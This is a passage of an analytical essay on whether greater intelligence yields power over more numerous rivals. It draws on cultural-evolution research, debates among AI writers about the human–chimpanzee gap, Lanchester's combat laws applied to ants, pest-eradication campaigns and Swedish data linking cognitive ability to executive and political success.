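In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Pinker gives reasoning a much larger role. Animals defend themselves with speed or armour and plants with poison, and these defences take many generations to evolve. People can invent a trap or a way of removing the poison within a lifetime, so other species cannot evolve new defences fast enough. One of his examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters filled the burrow with smoke, sealed the other entrances where the smoke came out, and dug in several wrong places. Then one hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot, dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

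Pinker acknowledges that the hunters had inherited some of this skill and improvised the rest, and he thinks that intelligence, language and cooperation each made the others more valuable. The remaining disagreement is about what social learning contributes. Pinker's side treats it mainly as a way to share the work of discovery, since everyone else can easily learn what one person has worked out.

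Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying is not enough to make a population better off. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988, a result known as Rogers's paradox. Suppose the right way of finding food is worth 10 units and working it out takes effort equal to 3 units, so people who learn alone end up with 7. Copying takes no effort, but in one generation in ten, the environment changes and the old method becomes worthless.

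The first few copiers get their methods from people who worked them out a generation earlier. These copiers are right 90% of the time and average 9 units, so natural selection favours them and their numbers grow. As they spread, more of them copy other copiers, and more of what they learn is out of date. When copiers make up about 74% of the population, only 70% of them have the right method. They then average 7 units, the same as people who learn alone, so copying stops spreading. The whole population also averages 7 units, as it did before anyone copied.

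Copying helps the population only if it also improves what people know. One way is to copy selectively. If people copy first but solve the problem themselves whenever the copied method fails, they get 10 units nine times in ten and 7 units otherwise, so the average rises to 9.7. This assumes that they notice the failure and can solve the problem, so the benefit of culture still depends on individual intelligence.

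Boyd and colleagues describe two other ways that require less of it. People can make small improvements to what they inherit, which is much easier than designing a good bow from scratch. They can also combine the methods of successful people. An Inuit hunter might copy the shape of one man's bow and the sinew lashing of another's, and end up with a bow better than either without knowing why.

Luke Rendell and colleagues ran a computer tournament, published in 2010, to test which mix of copying and innovation works best. It offered a €10,000 prize and drew 104 entries. Each entry controlled simulated creatures that could, in each round, try a new behaviour, observe others, or earn points by using a behaviour they already knew. The value of each behaviour changed over time. The winning program learned almost entirely by observing. This worked because other creatures mostly used the best behaviour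 they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already selected.

The winner was also good at judging when its information had become too old to trust, so it did not copy blindly. When the researchers filled a whole population with a single strategy, the strategies that had done well in the tournament tended to earn less on average than those that had done poorly, because they had relied on others to innovate. A strategy that beats its rivals can therefore leave everyone worse off if they all adopt it.

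People seem to be better at copying success than at reasoning from failure. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022) had participants design arrowheads for a virtual hunt in which a perfect design scored 1,000. Participants who could see designs better than their own averaged 822 and 797 in the two rounds that allowed it, compared with 626 and 639 for people working alone. Participants who could see only designs worse than their own did no better than people working alone, although simulations showed that they could have scored higher by applying a simple rule to those designs.

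### Whether tools improve without understanding

Boyd and colleagues predict that technology can improve beyond anyone's understanding of it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Its speed depended on how far the weights were from the hub and whether they balanced each other. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next person.

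The wheels got faster over the course of each chain, but people late in a chain were no better than those at the start at judging which of two pictured wheels would roll faster. In another version of the experiment, participants also passed on a written theory. The theories usually covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited them tended to neglect the other. Passing on an incomplete explanation can therefore hold back a technology.

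François Osiurak and colleagues disagreed. They think cumulative culture depends on technical reasoning, the ability to understand how physical objects act on each other. They partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and concluded that this ability was important both for improving the wheel and for learning from the previous person.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in 18 chains. Scores on the picture test were again unrelated to wheel speed. But the researchers also graded the participants' written theories, which improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. They argue that the picture test was a poor measure because it asked participants to compare wheels, whereas they had practised building them.

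That is a good objection to the original conclusion, but it doesn't establish that understanding made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits a fast wheel can describe a good design by looking at it, so the better wheels may have led to the better theories. The task is also unusually easy to solve by trial and error. With twelve positions on each of four spokes, there are only 20,736 possible designs, many of them nearly equivalent, and by the fourth generation people were close to the highest possible speed. Blind search would do much worse at improving a kayak or a steam engine. Also, all the participants in the third version were students or staff at a Swedish university, who already knew some physics.

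Osiurak's group also scanned people's brains while they watched videos of toolmaking, in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* (Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues, 2025). A left-brain region associated with technical reasoning was more active when someone made a tool or taught how to make it than when someone merely moved objects. But it was not more active when participants saw only a few stages of the tool and had to infer the rest, which is where reasoning should matter most. The researchers suspect that a few seconds per picture was too short. The scans suggest that people watching a craftsman do more than mimic, but they don't show that people understood what they saw.

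People who have nobody to copy provide more direct evidence for reasoning. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a basket-making experiment in which even people working alone refined their designs over several attempts, and attributes this to reasoning about cause and effect. A tradition has to start with someone who can improve a design without copying others.

### Population size and toolkits

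If technology improves because many people copy and tinker, larger populations should have better technology even when their members are no cleverer. Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2004. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the best of these becomes the model for the next generation. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

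Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how widely copies vary, and N is the number of learners. The natural logarithm of N appears because the best attempt improves only slowly as the number of attempts grows.

Suppose that α is 7 and β is 1. In a group of 100 people, average skill falls by about 1.8 units per generation. In a group of 1,000 it rises by about 0.5. The break-even point is about 620 people, so a group that shrinks below this size will gradually lose the skill. (A small population such as the Neanderthals' could fall behind in this way without any lack of intelligence.)

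The same equation implies that if people copied more accurately, so that α was 5 instead of 7, the break-even population would fall to about 83 and the group of 100 would improve. Cutting the typical copying loss by less than a third would make up for having about a seventh as many people. These values are only illustrative, but in a model of this kind a moderate lead in learning ability can offset a large disadvantage in numbers, as the middle version of the claim requires. Henrich's model gives mental ability at least as much weight as population size, though it is usually taken as evidence for the importance of the latter.

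Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had about 4,000 people and one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but that their descendants stopped doing both. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain difficult skills.

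Critics have offered other explanations. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanians had simple tools because these were adequate for getting the food available. Bone points may have been useful mainly for making warm clothes during the ice age, and people who could get seals and shellfish had less reason to fish. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues added that hunter-gatherers learn many skills from parents and other relatives rather than from the most skilled person in the population, which would weaken the effect of population size.

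Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, from 13 on Malekula, with about 1,100 people, to 71 in Hawaii, with about 275,000. But they compared only ten societies, and other researchers have found that among hunter-gatherers elsewhere, the risk of going hungry predicts complex tools better than population does. The Polar Inuit are a more convincing case of lost technology than the Tasmanians, because they plainly needed what they had lost. But their loss seems to have come from a sudden epidemic rather than the slow decline in Henrich's model.

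Laboratory experiments mostly support an effect of group size. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* and report that culture accumulates more readily in larger groups and groups that are only partly connected. In their own experiment, people combined virtual tools to build totem poles. Scores also rose with group size, and they rose along chains of people who inherited each other's discoveries.

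Some critics consider such comparisons unfair because four people who each work for 25 minutes should be compared with one person who works for 100. Derex and colleagues answer that this would favour the individual, who gets better with practice, forgets less of what was tried and never duplicates someone else's work. They are right that the two situations differ, but the differences they list are real advantages of a single mind. Humans need culture partly because each person dies after a few decades. An agent that lived much longer, or thought much faster, could accumulate more knowledge on its own.

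### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Writers on AI disagree about how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from better individual brains and how much from accumulated culture. Culture may have brought a gain that cannot be repeated.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to credit to cleverer brains, and how much to population and communication. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate much better. Any part of the gap that comes from numbers or from writing cannot also come from cleverer brains. But he doubts that communication would have been enough by itself. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.

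Yudkowsky then considers whether the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once. He suggests that people may be barely across it, since they cannot copy a complete skill from one person to another. The counterargument is that the first small step might bring most of the benefit. A thousand individuals who share a little of what they know might outcompete a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although it came later. He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed important thresholds but is "extremely skeptical" that none remain.

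Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the human brain. A household that already has enough light will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Similarly, if early humans had already had enough intelligence, their brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have remained worthwhile. This is good evidence for the weak version, but it doesn't show what the extra thinking was for. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that the growing body of culture created the pressure for better brains, because there was more to learn. In that case, large brains mainly benefited animals that already had something worth copying.

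The way Yudkowsky divides the credit would support the middle version only if a more intelligent agent could cross further thresholds. He makes that plausible, since humans cannot expand their brains or duplicate their best thinkers, but we can't tell from human history how much an agent would gain by crossing them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained the gap differently in a 2018 essay. He argued that evolution had hardly selected the ancestors of humans for technology or culture, because passing on knowledge mostly benefits the group rather than the individual who shares it. Fairly simple changes could therefore have made them much better at both, and once evolution found those changes, human abilities rose quickly. AI developers try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so he expects them to find comparable improvements early and to make rapid but continuous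 progress.

On this view, the human case exaggerates how much power a given gain in intelligence brings, because the gain happened to include a neglected skill with enormous effects. The middle version could still be true, but the situation it describes would arise less often, because one system would be less likely to gain a large lead suddenly.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this argument in 2020 and was only partly persuaded. An alternative explanation, which he thought about as likely as Christiano's, is that culture is useless until a species copies accurately enough and then becomes valuable very quickly. If each learner has a 90% chance of acquiring a skill correctly, the skill survives for ten steps on average, and at 95% it survives for twenty. Ngo also doubted that developers would notice every simple improvement, since AI researchers themselves neglected neural networks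 for years. If he is right, a small lead in one particular ability could produce a large lead in power, while a large lead in other abilities might produce very little.

Jan Kulveit thinks nobody knows enough to draw these lessons. His essay *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* responds to Quintin Pope, who argued that humans pulled ahead when they found a way to pass on what they learned before they died. Kulveit replies that animals already had many ways to do this, including imitation, so it would be surprising if evolution had left such a large benefit unused. He suggests that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread, vary and compete in human brains. This process produced things like the use of fire, language and trade much faster than genetic evolution could have.

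Kulveit also warns against inferring causes from what people are like today. Thousands of generations of living with culture have changed humans, just as breeding turned wolves into chihuahuas, whose small size and harmlessness don't explain why wolves succeeded. His caution is reasonable, but his argument about imitation is less convincing. He points to mirror neurons, monkey brain cells that respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees the same action. Yet monkeys copy techniques poorly, so they may lack the kind of transmission that Pope had in mind. If Kulveit is right, the human case supports neither a steady relation between intelligence and power nor a threshold.

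Archaeology provides some evidence that the change was gradual. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, estimated what kind of teaching people would have needed to pass on 103 practices from the past 3.3 million years. They conclude that people could explain things to each other, perhaps with gestures and some speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that modern language emerged between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These dates depend on their judgement of how hard each practice is to learn, but a development that took hundreds of thousands of years doesn't look like the result of one lucky change.

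Culture without better brains doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that abilities such as accurate copying, teaching and innovation evolved as adaptations to a way of life in which people moved between camps and cooperated with non-relatives. On this account, culture and intelligence developed together, so it makes little sense to credit either one with the whole gap. Carlsmith also defines intelligence broadly enough to include communication and cooperation, and much of what Boyd and colleagues call cultural learning would count as intelligence under that definition.

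Apes raised by people show how much culture depends on the learner. O'Madagain and Tomasello mention a bonobo that learned to make simple stone tools like those of early humans. Such apes spend their lives around human teachers and technology but learn very little from either. Franklin's men had capable brains but didn't know how to live in the Arctic. Amundsen was no more intelligent than Franklin's officers, but the Netsilik taught him. A large lead in intelligence is therefore most likely to make up for other disadvantages when the agent can also draw on what others know, as AI systems trained on human writing already can.

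## Species that win through numbers and fast reproduction

Larger populations can maintain more complicated skills, but numbers also help species whose members learn little from one another. Ants, rats and bacteria often hold out against stronger or cleverer rivals because they are numerous and replace their losses quickly. The middle version of the claim predicts that a large enough lead in intelligence will overcome a rival's advantage in numbers and reproduction. A simple mathematical theory shows how large this advantage can be in fights between groups.

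### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how an army's strength depends on its size and on how well each soldier fights. Suppose two armies with m and n soldiers shoot at each other in the open. Each army then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

dm/dt = −bn

dn/dt = −am

Here a is the rate at which each soldier in the first army kills enemies, and b is the same rate for the second army. The equations imply that am² − bn² stays constant throughout the battle, so the first army wins if am² is larger than bn² at the start. In this result, called Lanchester's square law, army size is squared because a larger army does more damage and takes longer to wear down.

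If 100 soldiers are each four times as effective as their opponents, their strength is 4 × 100² = 40,000. An army of 200 ordinary soldiers has the same strength, since 200² is also 40,000. An army of 300 would destroy the 100 and have about 224 soldiers left, the square root of 300² − 40,000.

The linear law applies when fighters can only meet one on one, as in a tunnel. The spare members of the larger army have to wait their turn, so an army's strength is ability times numbers. The 100 elite soldiers would now match 400 ordinary ones, and they would beat 300 with about 25 survivors.

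Biologists began applying these laws to ants in 1993, when Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge used the square law to explain why army ants hunt in swarms of workers smaller than their prey. *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) argued that the square law probably exaggerates the value of numbers among animals. Size and strength help an ant both to kill and to survive, whereas a rifle kills enemies but doesn't stop bullets. A tenth ant attacking the same opponent also adds less than the second did. In one version of their model, ability counts as much in defence as in attack, and each side's losses depend equally on the numbers on both sides. Fighters four times as good could then match 16 times as many opponents.

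Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles between termite colonies, with 25 workers on each side or 40 against 10. The larger side had an advantage, but it was smaller than Lanchester's square law predicts and had a different cause. Termites killed more effectively when they had nestmates around them.

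Terrain matters roughly as Lanchester expected. *Ant warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) describes simulated battles in the video game Age of Empires II. A small force of strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen in the open, and nine knights could beat up to 70 when water split up the battlefield. The researchers then put 20 Australian meat ants into plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose to meat ants in single combat. Fewer meat ants died when narrow wooden strips on the floor broke up the space.

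"Ability" in these experiments means size and strength, so they test intelligence only indirectly. But they show how much a smarter side would have to make up for when outnumbered. Under the square law, a group facing ten times its number needs fighters a hundred times as effective. It would do better to fight in a tunnel or avoid the fight, but ants in a dish can do neither. Chimpanzees can stay away, and a square-law model in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* predicts that they should join a group fight only when they outnumber their rivals by 1.5 to 1. The model successfully predicted how willing wild chimpanzees were to approach when researchers played recorded calls.

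### Cheaper workers

An ant colony can use its food to raise a few well-protected workers or many less protected ones. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, used X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species to measure how much of an ant's body is cuticle, the hard outer skeleton. Cuticle contains a lot of nitrogen, which is scarce in many ants' diets. Among workers, it made up 6.6% to 35% of the body's volume.

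Workers in species with larger colonies had less cuticle for their body size. They weren't smaller, though earlier researchers had expected them to be. Thinner cuticle and larger colonies probably reinforce each other, since a colony can produce more workers when each takes fewer resources to make, and a worker with many nestmates needs less armour. Matte and colleagues found slightly more support for the idea that thinner cuticle led to larger colonies, but the difference was too small to settle which came first.

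Ants with less cuticle, their outer armour, split into new species faster, but colony size by itself had no detectable link with the rate. Numbers alone therefore don't explain the faster speciation. Thinner cuticle may also have let ants live where nitrogen is scarce. Nor does forming many species show that ants dominate their rivals.

Matte and colleagues measured ants' armour but not their brains, so their study doesn't show that ants prospered by becoming less intelligent. They point out that a colony that puts less nitrogen into cuticle could use the nitrogen saved for its workers' muscles and brains as well as for extra workers.

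In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy the brains of workers from 11 related species used. Brains accounted for 38% of resting energy use in the species with the smallest workers and 6% in the species with the largest. Species with larger colonies had neither larger brains for their body size nor brains that used more energy.

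Harvester ants seem to have evolved larger colonies without needing better individual brains, though there is no clear sign that their brains got worse. The brains of more recently evolved species used less energy per gram, but Perl and colleagues link this to larger bodies rather than larger colonies. Among other ants, larger colonies go with relatively larger brains in some groups and relatively smaller brains in certain fungus-growing ants, so there is no general rule that ants trade intelligence for numbers.

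### The Argentine ant

Larger-brained vertebrates are usually better at settling in new places, but the most damaging invasive ants outcompete other species because of how their colonies work, not because of superior intelligence. The Argentine ant, only two or three millimetres long, has spread from South America to much of the world. Where it invades, the number of native ants can fall by more than 90%, according to *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems*.

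Most ant colonies fight their neighbours. Eyer, Espinoza and colleagues (2019), in *The underdog invader*, explain that almost all the invasive ants researchers had studied form supercolonies, networks of nests whose workers tolerate each other. Each nest has many queens, and some leave on foot with workers to start new nests nearby. One Argentine ant supercolony extends over 6,000 kilometres. Because these ants lose few workers to their own species, they can compete with other species in huge numbers. Supercolonies aren't essential to invasion, though. Eyer and colleagues found that the dark rover ant had spread across the southern United States even though each nest they tested in Texas was a separate colony, usually with a single queen.

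*Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues, 2014) describes staged battles between the invasive ant *Lasius neglectus* and a slightly larger native relative that is stronger in duels. The natives' strength made up for being outnumbered two to one, but not three to one. With ten ants on each side, an average of 7.6 natives and 3.6 invaders were alive after five hours. When five natives faced ten invaders, they lost fewer than one ant on average and killed more than half of their opponents. When five faced fifteen, an average of only 1.4 natives survived, compared with 12.6 invaders.

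Argentine ants also did worse than two native species from Portuguese orange groves in five-minute one-on-one encounters, according to Zina, Conde and colleagues' *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant* (2024). The researchers then let whole colonies compete for honeydew, a sugary liquid that sap-sucking insects produce. Argentine ants sent about seven and a half times as many workers to a source that the native *Tapinoma nigerrimum* held as to an undefended one, but the native ants kept the food.

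Zina and colleagues think strong native ants may explain why one citrus-growing region of southern Portugal had no Argentine ants, although the species has been in the country since the 1890s. Their experiment used one colony of each species, so it cannot establish how often native ants would resist. The common black garden ant also resists Argentine ants. *The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* reports that fewer than 5% of black garden ant workers died in encounters with colonizing Argentine ants.

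Another invader, the Asian needle ant, can displace even Argentine ants. *Propagule Pressure and Climate Contribute to the Displacement of Linepithema humile* reports that needle ants found and controlled less of the bait than Argentine ants did where the two species overlapped. In laboratory contests over nest sites, needle ants displaced more Argentine ants when they had more workers or had settled first. Arriving early can therefore matter, as can numbers and strength.

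### Ants and people in the same maze

Large groups may also think better than their members do. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues tested this in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* with a task that both ants and people can do alone or together: moving a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the researchers built the maze in different sizes and tested single ants, groups of about seven and groups of about 80. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which mistook the object for food. The human volunteers worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their facial expressions.

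Individual people easily beat individual ants because they planned ahead, but groups of ants did much better than single ants. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* explains that a group of ants has a kind of short-term memory that a single ant lacks. Once the group is moving in one direction, it tends to keep going, so it repeats fewer mistakes. People who couldn't communicate did worse in groups than alone. They tended to go along with the consensus, so the group tried the most obvious moves first, and these were often wrong. Groups of people who could talk performed about as well as their average member.

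The slowest human groups did worse than the best ant groups, but that doesn't show that ants are generally better at the puzzle. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, said in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that one person solves it more easily than a large group of ants. Eighty ants therefore did not make up for the difference in intelligence, even at a task that suits them unusually well. The experiment is stronger evidence that intelligent individuals can lose some of their advantage when they have to act together than that numbers can make up for lower intelligence.

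### Failed attempts to control pests and disease

Humans are far more intelligent than any pest, yet some pests have survived centuries of human efforts to get rid of them. Their survival shows that people cannot always get what they want from a less intelligent opponent, although it doesn't mean that the pests dominate people.

The best-known failure is the Australian emu cull of 1932. Wheat farmers in Western Australia asked for help against about 20,000 emus, and the army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The birds scattered into small groups when the shooting started and were hard to hit at a distance. By Meredith's own count, his men used 9,860 rounds to kill 986 emus, about 5% of the birds. But this was a very small effort. The government later paid a bounty for each dead emu, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months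 of 1934. Farmers also put up better fences, so they could protect the wheat without killing every bird.

Rats are harder to control because they breed so fast. If poison killed 90% of a city's rats and the survivors then doubled in number every two months, the population would be back to its old size in less than seven months. Rats are also wary of unfamiliar food and avoid anything that has made them sick. People got around this with warfarin, a poison that acts so slowly that rats don't connect their sickness with the bait. It came into use around 1950, but by 1958 rats on a Scottish farm had evolved resistance.

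Bacteria evolve faster still. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. An infection of ten billion bacteria would contain about 100 resistant ones before the patient took the first pill, and these would survive and multiply. Doctors can use two drugs at once. If resistance to each is equally rare and arises independently, only one bacterium in 10<sup>16</sup> resists both, and the infection has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one. This is a major reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together. Even so, resistant tuberculosis has spread, partly because many patients received the wrong drugs or stopped taking them early.

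Established invasive ants have survived much larger campaigns than the emu cull. Lymbery and colleagues estimate that invasive ants cost tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide. From the late 1950s, the United States spread insecticide over millions of acres in the South to eradicate the red imported fire ant. The poison also killed native ants, and the fire ants often returned before the native ants did. When New Zealand found a fire ant nest at Auckland Airport in 2001, it eradicated the ants before they could spread. It succeeded because it had far fewer ants to find, not because New Zealanders were cleverer than Americans.

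Native ants might help control invasive ones. In *Discovering Native Ant Species*, about 80% of fire ants died within 36 hours when ten of them faced ten workers of the native species *Monomorium chinense*, although another native species lost badly to them. Lymbery and colleagues suggest putting natural debris back on cleared ground so that large native ants no longer have to fight in the open. With either method, people would use their understanding of how ants compete to help the native species, instead of killing the invasive ants one by one.

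### Eradications that worked

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, although Edward Jenner had demonstrated a vaccine in 1796. The World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus was vulnerable because it infected only humans and so could not return from an animal host, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and one vaccination protected people for years. Health workers could stop an outbreak by finding each patient and vaccinating the people nearby. Eradication took so long after Jenner's discovery largely because it was hard to organise and pay for such a campaign and to keep vaccine usable in hot countries.

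The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. The American entomologist Edward Knipling realised that people could use sterile males to suppress it, because females usually mate only once. Workers breed huge numbers of flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them. Suppose a wild population of a million males and a million females would normally grow fivefold in each generation. If people release nine million sterile males, only one mating in ten produces young, and the next generation has 500,000 of each sex. Releasing nine million more each time reduces the following generations to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50. Sterile males work better as the population shrinks, whereas the last survivors are the hardest to reach with poison.

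Releasing sterile flies cleared the screwworm from the United States, Mexico and Central America by 2006. Keeping it out depended on continuing the releases in Panama to stop wild flies from moving north. The screwworm began spreading back through Central America in 2023 and reached Mexico in 2024.

People have also cleared rats from hundreds of islands. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poison bait between 2011 and 2015, and inspectors later found no surviving rats. Glaciers that rats couldn't cross divided the island, so the team could clear one area at a time. No city has tried anything similar, because the poison would endanger people and pets, and new rats would arrive from outside.

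The emus and city rats therefore mostly show a limit on the effort people were willing to make. Malaria is better evidence of a limit on what intelligence could achieve. The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate it in 1955, which cost far more than the one against smallpox. The campaign eliminated malaria from much of Europe and several other places. But mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT, malaria parasites evolved resistance to the drug chloroquine, and governments lost interest as costs rose. The organisation gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Lack of effort does not fully explain this failure, though a more intelligent species might have found a better method in time.

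Intelligence and effort are also harder to separate than they seem, because effort requires resources. The successful campaigns had aircraft, fly factories or the cooperation of most of the world's governments, as well as clever plans. They show that intelligence can make resources far more effective against a numerous enemy, but they are weak evidence for the middle version of the claim, since people were not short of resources. The failures are weak evidence against the strong version, because people usually rule out methods that would harm bystanders. An agent that didn't care about bystanders could use more brutal methods that need fewer resources.

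## Cognitive ability and power among individual people

People differ far less in intelligence from one another than from rats or emus, but the evidence about people is better. Researchers can test thousands of young people and find out decades later which of them gained power.

Patel thinks cognitive ability and power are only weakly connected. In his May 2026 essay, he argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate, and much less from clever scheming. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president great authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their rules reward strategic reasoning in particular. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suggests that extreme power may correlate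 even less with abstract reasoning than with height.

He is right about where a president's power comes from. A president who leaves office immediately loses most of his power but is just as intelligent as before. Ability and power could still go together closely, though, if voters, parties and company boards tend to give authority to more intelligent people. Sweden has unusually good data on this, because for decades it tested the cognitive ability of nearly every man at about 18, before military service.

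### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the military test scores of 1.3 million Swedish men with later company records. About 26,000 of the men had run a company. The written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. The military also measured each man's height, and a psychologist interviewed him to judge what economists call noncognitive ability, meaning qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

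In companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), the median chief executive had outscored 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of running a company of any size, giving noncognitive ability 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Patel's guess about height is wrong for Swedish executives, although an extra centimetre counted nearly as much as an extra IQ point. He is right that other qualities matter more than reasoning. The estimate may somewhat understate the role of reasoning, because the psychologists considered a man's test results when they judged his character.

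The heads of large companies were bright, but fewer than one in five belonged to the top 5% in cognitive ability, and on average they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers. Adams and colleagues conclude that the three traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" seems too strong for cognitive ability alone, since nearly a third of these executives scored in the range of the bottom three-quarters of men.

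Family firms fit Patel's argument well. Founders and heirs who ran them scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability (about 7.5 IQ points) than the heads of other companies, before adjusting for company size. Heirs get their authority from the family's shares, so they don't have to impress a board first.

### Top earners

Income is a rougher measure of power, but it covers many more people. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although Linköping University (2023) reports that they earned twice as much as the next 2–3%. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests luck and family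 background as explanations.

The levelling off may be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in a preliminary draft titled *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for it among Finnish conscripts, 336,000 of whom had complete records. Up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, the two countries look almost the same. Above that, average ability in Finland kept rising, and rose faster towards the top, even though the Finnish records cap the highest wages, which should have made a rise harder to see. Terviö cannot explain the difference. He wonders whether the countries treat business owners' income differently, or whether some future high earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test. Adams and colleagues found that ability also rose steadily with pay among Swedish chief executives, so the levelling off may come from other kinds of top earner.

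In both countries, the highest earners scored, on average, well below the highest scorers. Even in Finland, the average man in the top 1% of earners was only at about the 80th percentile in ability. Neither country's nine-point scale is much use for studying genius, because the top score was meant for the best 4% of men and doesn't separate the very bright from the extraordinary.

### Politicians and presidents

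*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study people who hold power more directly. Swedish mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. The table gives the paper's average scores for 2011 on a scale from 1 to 9. The leadership score is the psychologist's rating from the interview. The average man scored about 5 on both cognitive ability and leadership.

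| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Political scientists were cleverer on average than the politicians they study but scored much lower on leadership, which is roughly the pattern Patel describes.

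A privileged childhood might produce both high scores and a political career, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected councillors with their brothers. Councillors outscored their brothers in cognitive ability by 70% as much as they outscored the population, so family background explains only a minority of their lead over the population. Parties also tended to put abler candidates higher on their lists, which largely determine who wins a seat. In Sweden, then, intelligence is one of the things that helps a person gain authority, so the two are not competing explanations of political power.

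Because American leaders rarely publish their test scores, Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018), in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, looked at where 11,745 rich or powerful Americans had studied. About half had attended a university whose average admission scores were in the top 1%. The share ranged from 20.6% of members of the House of Representatives to 90.1% of academics at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Wai and colleagues infer that people in the top 1% of ability hold about fifty times as many of these positions as their share of the population would predict.

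That figure is probably much too high. Elite universities also admit athletes and the children of former students, and they provide connections that could lead to power by themselves. In the Swedish scores, which are direct measurements, only 17% of the heads of large companies were even in the top 4%.

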